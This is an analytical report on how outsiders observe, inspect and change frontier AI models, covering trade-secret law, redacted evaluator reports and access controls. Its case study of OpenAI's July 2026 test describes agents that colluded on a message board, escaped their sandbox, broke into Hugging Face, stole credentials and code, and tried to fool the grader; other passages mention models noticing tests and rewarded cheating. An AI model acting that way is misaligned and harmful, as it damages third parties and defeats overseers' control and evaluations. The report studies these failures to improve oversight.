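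Observation, inspection and modification are each possible without the other two. An analyst can count a data centre's cooling units without using a model, and a hobbyist can fine-tune a model without testing the result. The three conditions are therefore neither nested nor mutually dependent as a matter of logic. Nesting would mean that outsiders have to observe before they can inspect, and inspect before they can modify anything. Mutual dependence would mean that observation also needs inspection and modification. The conditions start to depend on one another when people want to draw a conclusion from what they have done, or get something fixed.

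### What each condition needs from the others

An inspector can test a model without knowing anything about its developer. But to conclude that a company's chatbot is safe, the inspector must also know, through observation, that the chatbot runs on the model they tested and uses the same surrounding software, which OpenAI calls the "harness" in an article on outside evaluations. The harness can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes, so testing the right model with a different harness may give the wrong answer.

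Inspectors also need observation to know what to ask for, and when. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that companies would use the most advanced systems internally first, and inspectors cannot ask to see a model they have never heard of. In 2024 UK AISI, the British government institute that later tested GPT-5.5, suggested testing a model again whenever it beats the previous best during training, after significant updates, and when outside advances give its users new abilities. An institute can follow this schedule only if the developer tells it about the first two events.

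Observation depends much less on inspection. Outsiders can follow a company's spending, incidents and internal rules without examining a model. But inspection helps them catch false statements. If a company reports that it has fixed a bias, for example, they can test the old and new versions to check.

Anyone with the right access can change a model without inspecting it first. But to know whether the change worked, they have to compare the model before and after, which requires some inspection. A few black-box tests may be enough if the fault is obvious, but not if the model might hide it. When Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, so Apollo was less confident that the improvement was real.

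Inspection also helps in choosing what to change, though it isn't strictly necessary. Apollo Research distinguishes between a fault that comes from one bad dataset and a fault that hundreds of training tasks each reward a little. A developer can delete the dataset, but deleting any one of the tasks would achieve almost nothing. Apollo suggests finding two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, then examining only the data used between them to determine which kind of fault it is.

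Inspectors can do a lot without changing a model, so modification is strictly needed only for questions about how the model would behave if someone altered it. In practice, it may also be the only way to overcome a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic has done this by suppressing the internal signals linked to that awareness. But changes can also make later inspection harder. Apollo points out that each repair a developer makes during training may be reasonable, but that a long series of repairs itself acts like training and may select for a model whose faults no longer show.

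Modification and observation depend less on each other. Someone who orders a change needs to know about every copy of the model in use to tell whether the company has made the change. A modification such as adding a watermark can help outsiders observe where people use a model's output, but they can observe a great deal without modifying the model.

### Partial cases

In practice, outsiders usually have some of the three conditions and lack others.

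| Case | Observe | Inspect | Change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from a secretive company | Only what the company publishes | The weights, but not the training data | Their own copy | Why the model behaves as it does, and what the company uses internally |
| Fine-tuning service | Very little | Mostly answers | Whatever the service allows | What else the fine-tuning altered inside the model |
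| Embedded evaluator | Much of what the agreement covers | Selected models and records | Nothing | Getting a fault fixed |
| Fully open model | How the developers built it | Weights, data and code | Their own copy, or a retrained model | The stronger commercial models |
| Company attacked by another company's agents | Traces on its own systems | Nothing | Only its own defences | Whose model it was, and how to stop it |

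The fully open model allows observation, inspection and modification, so the three are compatible, but it gives outsiders little influence over the stronger closed models. Embedded evaluators can get access to a powerful model but have to persuade its owner to change it.

A company can also be open about one part of a model and closed about the rest. Ferrari's chapter mentions Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM model. Google named the databases it used for fine-tuning, which included more than 200,000 sets of medical questions and answers, but did not release PaLM itself. A doctor could check whether the medical examples were sound, but not what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

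### The attack on Hugging Face

The last row of the table describes what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Without being told to, they found one another, got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they took login details, some internal data and four private collections of code.

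Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its usual safeguards off.

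The attack had a long history inside the company. The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages; by 26 May, some have reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents misusing an internal service during a test | Responders; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
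| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | Responders found the break-in, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face, then the public |
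| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family of models | OpenAI |

### What each condition alone could have revealed

Someone who followed only what OpenAI published would have learned nothing before the attack. An outside observer who received the company's internal alerts could have known by late June that agents were communicating and misusing an internal service. But OpenAI's own responders had those facts and let the test continue. Without examining the model, an observer might have mistaken the alerts for an ordinary security problem rather than something the model had learned to do.

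A conventional inspection would probably have missed the danger. The messages from May support Apollo Research's point that the behaviour arose long before the final checkpoint. The main model was also never due for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

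Even an inspector with access to the model could easily have chosen the wrong test. The exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. An inspector who set solvable tasks with a short time limit would therefore have seen much less of this behaviour. An inspector who tested the model as part of a product would also have seen much less of it, because OpenAI later found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions.

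An inspector could have learned much more from the training records. When OpenAI reviewed them, it found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident, and that training had rewarded some of it. An inspector who only counted unauthorised messages between agents would have missed a change in one of these runs, where the overall rate stayed roughly constant but the more serious messages, such as those sharing data the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

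The incident supports Apollo's case for inspecting models during training, although the problem was simpler than the one that worries Apollo most, a model that conceals a lasting goal of its own. These agents tried to deceive the automatic grader and said so explicitly in their chains of thought. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate has the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that the warning signs were readable and were not monitored closely enough.

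OpenAI could also make modifications, and did so before the attack. On 5 and 6 July it repaired the service that the agents had misused. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The repair changed the agents' environment but not the model, which had learned in training to look for such openings. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

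The later shutdown shows why modification needs observation. By 23 July, staff had reported stopping all work involving this family of models, but six days later OpenAI found another checkpoint still running. Since even the company could lose track of a checkpoint, an outside authority that ordered a shutdown would need a reliable list of checkpoints to know whether the company had obeyed.

### What the outside investigators could not check

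Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence than an ordinary tester. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question or run new experiments on the model that most of the agents used, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it limited the investigators to studying what the agents had already done.

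The investigators also depended on OpenAI to find the right records. They began with about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196, with some overlap. The larger set allowed them to correct at least one basic mistake. They had thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had been organising much of the work.

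OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions better would help if OpenAI is right, but would do little about agents studying the scoring system.

The agreed scope covered seven questions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but must rely on OpenAI's account of most of what happened in May and June. Those months matter most to the argument that outsiders should inspect models during training.

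### Whether one condition can make up for another

Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A researcher who wants to know whether an open-weight model will explain how to make a poison does not need to observe the company, because the question concerns only the model, which the researcher can download. Good training records can likewise partly make up for weak inspection when a finished model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

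The power to switch a model off can also make up for a poor understanding of it. OpenAI only had to know that the research model was dangerous and where it was running to stop it, but would have had to work out which parts of its training had gone wrong to repair it. A regulator could likewise order a shutdown after fairly little inspection, although the model's benefits would be lost and the regulator would have trouble justifying the order if the evidence was weak.

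Access to one model can help people investigate another. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse the attack, because safety filters had blocked its forensic work. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy," the company complained in a statement quoted by The Record. METR and Redwood's researchers had the same trouble when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, until OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters, which they called crucial to their work. Both groups needed a model with fewer restrictions, but only Hugging Face could get one without asking the company whose agents it was investigating.

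The Record found it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI's later account suggests it might have. Its own alert on 19 July started the search, and its staff then found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and could confirm that the details matched. Each company held evidence the other needed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

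Observation and inspection cannot replace the ability to get a model changed. An embedded evaluator who had understood everything in June could have warned OpenAI, and perhaps the public, but could not have stopped the test.

### Someone obliged to act

OpenAI met all three conditions before the attack. It could observe its own systems, inspect every checkpoint, and change or stop any model. It still let the test continue on 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July. Meeting these conditions makes it possible to act on a danger but does not oblige anyone to act.

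OpenAI has since tried to create such a duty for its staff. If the responsible teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working out who may decide to pause a test, isolate a system or let work resume. The new rule should help when the evidence is ambiguous, because someone now has to justify continuing, whereas in June someone had to justify stopping. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can relax it, and an outsider who thought staff had ignored an alert could not enforce it.

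In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a stricter duty, imposed by regulation. Developers would have to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and halt development if they could not justify those assumptions or if the tests revealed unacceptable danger. OpenAI assumed, among other things, that its test environment would contain the agents. By 5 July the company had evidence that agents had taken control of a service inside that environment, so under this proposal it would have needed a much better argument before starting again two days later.

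But Barnett and Thiergart also think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so their rule, taken literally, would stop a good deal of present AI development, including tests that help people discover dangers. A legislator who wanted the testing to continue could choose a narrower trigger, such as agents getting out of a test environment, and require a pause until someone other than the developer had reviewed the cause. The reviewer would need all three conditions: records of what had happened, access to the model and its training, and a way to check that the repair had worked on every copy still in use.

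## Trade secrets and the redaction of findings

When a reviewer asks for a model's training records, the company may answer that they are trade secrets. The claim is often correct, but "trade secret" has a specific legal meaning, and a company can use the term long before any court has agreed that it applies.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, passed the same year, has much the same test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have value because others who could profit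 from it do not know it and could not readily work it out by proper means.

A collection can qualify as a trade secret even if every item in it is public. For example, a developer's selection of large websites, and the weight it gives each one, may be secret. Neither law protects a company against a rival that makes the same discovery independently.

Publication ends the protection because the information is no longer secret, and a court cannot undo the disclosure. Confidential disclosure need not end it. Companies routinely share secrets with employees, lawyers and suppliers under confidentiality agreements, which count as reasonable steps to keep the information secret. An auditor can sign such an agreement, and the law can bind a regulator in a similar way. The directive also leaves in place any rules that require companies to give information to public authorities in the public interest.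 Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep information out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an inspector.

### Applying the test to an AI company

| Information | Where the claim is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed models, because a rival could use a stolen copy at once | Open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Training methods | Unpublished techniques that improve a model or make training cheaper | Techniques that competitors have published or found for themselves |
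| Data sources | The exact mix of sources, and how the developer filters them | The name of a single website, whose owner can often see the developer's crawler in the site's logs |
| Computing budgets | How the company divides its chips between experiments and stages of training | Rough totals, which outsiders can estimate |
| Safety-test results | Unpublished test questions, and scores that reveal what an unreleased model can do | The fact that a released model failed a test |
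| Incident records | Details of the company's security systems | The fact that an incident happened, especially if the victim knows |

In the weak claims about tests and incidents, the company values secrecy mainly because disclosure might drive customers away. Knowing that another company's monitoring missed something does not help anyone build a better model. A lawyer could argue that the secrecy still has commercial value, since a rival could mention the failure in its sales pitch, but if embarrassment were enough, a company could call almost any bad news a trade secret. The European directive also protects people who reveal a secret to expose misconduct, if they act to protect the general public interest.

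### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI has tested how far a state can go in ordering publication. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement until the court decided the case.

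xAI mainly argued that the state was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as such property under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI law. AB 2013 has exceptions for some security and defence purposes but none for trade secrets. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that shows competitors how the company trains its models.

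Both sides can cite *Monsanto*, in which a chemical company had given the government health and safety data about its pesticides. The Court held that the government could owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data that a company submitted knowing the government might disclose it. California could argue that anyone who released a model after September 2024, when AB 2013 became law, knew the terms. That argument would be harder to make for older models, which the law also covers. Even a strong public-health interest does not always defeat a claim of this kind. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

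xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Courts are fairly lenient towards laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information. LawAI reports that xAI wanted stricter review because AB 2013 regulates speech on the basis of its content. The third argument was that the law is too vague for a developer to know what it must publish. In its motion, xAI made the vagueness claim against the statute as a whole and the other two only against its application to xAI.

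California opposed the motion on 2 February 2026. The statute helps the state's case because it requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets, which a developer may be able to write without revealing anything valuable.

On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* reports that he criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", meaning that the company had not shown which of its own secrets the law would expose. On the speech claim, MLex (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

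Bernal decided only that xAI had not yet produced enough evidence to suspend AB 2013. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the law stayed in force and that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Whether the law is constitutional is still undecided, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* goes too far in describing this as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, which weakens xAI's claim that compliance would ruin it. But those summaries are very general. If the law requires nothing more specific, publishing one would do xAI little harm but would also tell authors little of use. If the law requires more detail, xAI's claim becomes stronger. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as California does in SB 53.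 LawAI calls such provisions a safety valve but notes that they may also undercut transparency.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

An evaluator's contract can let the developer redact much more than trade secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

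METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because each generation of models could help build the next one faster, leaving people less time to notice and fix problems. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, though it supplied free tokens.

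METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

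The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

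Much of the other evidence is missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers who want to know whether the pace will double again therefore get an answer without the reasoning behind it.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers can see which arguments rest on redacted material. Some of the descriptions are vague because it was hard to be specific without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

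How much a reader can check depends on the claim.

| METR's claim | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before | The method and the scores of released models; not the scores of internal ones |
| The ratio is 1.4 with all developers' models included | Most of it, from public results |
| AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration | Very little, because this is a judgement based largely on internal evidence |
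| No bottleneck is in sight | Almost nothing |

Mowshowitz notes that including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason if AI is already advancing too fast. It would justify withholding a training method, but less clearly justifies withholding evidence that only shows how fast Anthropic is moving. However, a detailed account of which experiments succeeded could help a rival choose its own.

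METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Redaction does more harm when evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear, because a competent evaluator can summarise clear evidence with little loss. A second group of experts might reach a different conclusion from the redacted evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations can find out.

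### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The assessment also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

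The public sentence was not false, but it left out most of the doubt, which was relevant to Anthropic's own safety rules. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

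Anthropic has had the same difficulty with evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Mythos, quotes the company's claim that human research, rather than AI, had produced the gains it could identify. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved and called this its most direct evidence, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", so readers have to take its word here too.

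### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company had a week to hand it over or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The letter gave this one general reason for all the redactions. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", but called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

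Byrne replied the same day, under the same title (2026), and accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but said that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne's new request is for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right about the legal principle, since a trade secret can stay protected after it is disclosed in confidence. Anthropic could still reasonably worry that a committee of politicians is more likely than a small team of evaluators to leak the evidence, or might decide that the public should see it. But in the letter, White explained only why publication would be harmful.

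### METR's October review

Two weeks before the November assessment, METR published a smaller study of another part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the redacted document that the company released in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that models pursuing aims their developers did not intend posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, without the broad access that Anthropic promised METR in October.

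Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report, however carefully, could have ended up too confident in the monitoring.

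Anthropic had more power over this review than over the November assessment, because it could veto publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. In November, Anthropic could not suppress the main conclusions, but it removed most of the best evidence for them. Contract terms are therefore a poor guide to how much a reader will learn. Still, a veto matters even if a company never uses it, because the public would probably not hear about a review that the company had blocked.

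### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the employees who answer their questions. Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

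OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

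The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Each also gave a separate account.

| Researcher | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR; "Talking to METR was my job" |
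| Wang | OpenAI's reason was access to an executive's email; the company had granted this for recruiting and had not removed it when Wang asked |
| Balesni | The three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests |

The letter also says that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

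Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The two sides may agree that Korbak was allowed to talk to METR, since by his account the complaint was about how he did so. OpenAI could have had good reason to act if one of the three had shared something that METR did not need. But the evidence that would settle the matter is confidential, and OpenAI has a right to protect some of it, including private information about its staff.

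American law offers little protection to someone who tells an evaluator too much. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who report a suspected violation of the law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Neither list includes an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee who deals with evaluators therefore needs clear written instructions about what to share, ideally ones the evaluator has also seen. Without them, the employee's safest choice is to say as little as possible, and the evaluator may never learn what the employee left out.

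The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI gave METR a new assessment in November, so it has not ended that work. Apollo Research's complaint about the scope of its pilot resembles the fear about narrower access, but nothing public connects the complaint with the dismissals.

### Rivals, thieves and embarrassing facts

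Companies give some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR tested this explanation in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by comparing the full and public versions of the report. It found that Anthropic had cut fairly little, mostly technical details about data filtering, training methods and differences between models. METR agreed that these details could plausibly help competitors and that publishing them would have done little or nothing for safety.

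Theft is also a real danger. In May 2026 attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR called this and an earlier theft near-misses, and spent more on security (METR, 2026). This danger is a reason to give out few copies of a company's secrets, and it applies to confidential disclosure as much as to publication.

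The misuse argument for redaction is strongest for instructions, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. It also applies to gaps in monitoring, which someone inside the company could exploit. Once the company closes a gap, it has much less reason to hide that the gap existed, so redactions of such gaps could have an expiry date.

Critics suspect that companies also use secrecy to hide facts that make them look bad, and two of the cases above give this some support. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic sounded more certain that its research was below the factor of two than it did in the private version. It also left out examples that made its monitoring look weaker. In both cases, the missing material would have made readers more worried. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

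But Anthropic has also let METR publish plenty of unflattering material, including the comparison between the two versions and the statement that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR (2026) also reported a counting mistake in Anthropic's February risk report, which had treated a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". A company determined to hide embarrassing facts would have been stricter. More likely, the staff who decide what to cut know how a detail could help a rival and have less reason to think about how a reader could use it, so their cuts can mislead readers without anyone intending it.

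Even if every redaction were justified, the public would still have to trust someone else's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Financial auditors can give a short verdict because their profession has agreed how to check accounts. Researchers have not settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so they need to see the evidence to check whether the evaluators' methods work. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions in the November report, but was willing to accept them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study.

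### Telling readers what is missing

METR partly addresses the problem of redaction by insisting on the right to say whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing material. The statements it has published vary a great deal.

| METR publication | What readers learned about redactions |
|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | The cuts to Anthropic's report were small and justified; only those about differences between models were material to METR's assessment |
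| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Nothing important to the conclusions was missing, except where the text said so |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A reader can give considerable weight to the reasoning in the May report, but should treat the November report more as expert testimony. Without the statements, the two reports would look equally well supported.

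For the 2025 review, METR assessed the redactions at Anthropic's request. It considered their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. This is more useful than only noting that something is missing, because the evaluator has read both versions and can say whether the stated reasons are true. By contrast, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

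An evaluator can sometimes get a company to disclose part of what it redacted. In 2025 METR recommended summarizing a redacted passage because it thought readers needed to know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between Claude Opus 4 and an older model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4. The estimate stayed secret, but readers learned what kind of evidence Anthropic had and that METR had seen it.

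This remedy is limited because the evaluator decides which redactions are important, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affects what it contests. Readers who see only a note about a missing passage also cannot judge whether they would have agreed with METR's interpretation of it. But they can use the note to work out what to ask for. Byrne's committee could request the missing evidence because METR had said publicly that Anthropic removed it.

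## Access controls and ways to inspect without disclosure

Evaluators such as METR get much of their evidence from the company that developed the model. Most outside researchers have to collect their own, usually by using the product as ordinary customers. The company decides what they may try, how often, and which version of the model they get.

### The controls a researcher meets

| Control | What it protects | What it blocks |
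|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The company's right to act against misuse and copying | Deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |
| Account bans | The public, from people who misuse the model | Long studies, and any test that looks like misuse |
| Usage limits | Computing capacity; the model, from rivals who copy it by collecting its answers | Large samples, and so the search for rare faults |
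| Safety filters | The public, from dangerous answers | Tests of what the model would do without them |
| Silent model updates | Users, when the company repairs a fault quickly | Repeating an earlier test on the same model |
| Release to selected partners | The public, from abilities that criminals could use | Every test by anyone the company has not chosen |
| Security rules on weights | The company's investment, and safeguards that a thief could remove | White-box tests and unrestricted fine-tuning |

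To test whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which looks to the company just like a real attempt. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem" repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. The artist spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts because Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked the artist's credit cards and email addresses.

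Most of this evidence is anecdotal. It comes from the researchers' own experience and their colleagues', and the researchers withheld many details to protect people's anonymity. They also point out that their sample leaves out anyone too worried about the consequences to start.

Usage limits matter most when a fault is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers, a researcher needs about 30,000 answers. With a limit of 500 a day, collecting them takes two months, and the company may update the model in the meantime. All the companies in the 2025 transparency index published change logs, but researchers can only use a log to learn that the model has changed, and they need the old version to repeat a test.

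Safety filters make results harder to interpret. When a commercial system refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model declined, a separate filter blocked the request, or the interface cut off the answer. A researcher could mistakenly attribute to the model a refusal that came from a filter, which the company can remove at any time.

Some models are not open to ordinary customers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates three groups that want access to powerful models: governments, independent evaluators, and cybersecurity researchers who use them for defence. A scheme for one group may not help the others. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. But it does not extend to other types of evaluation (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

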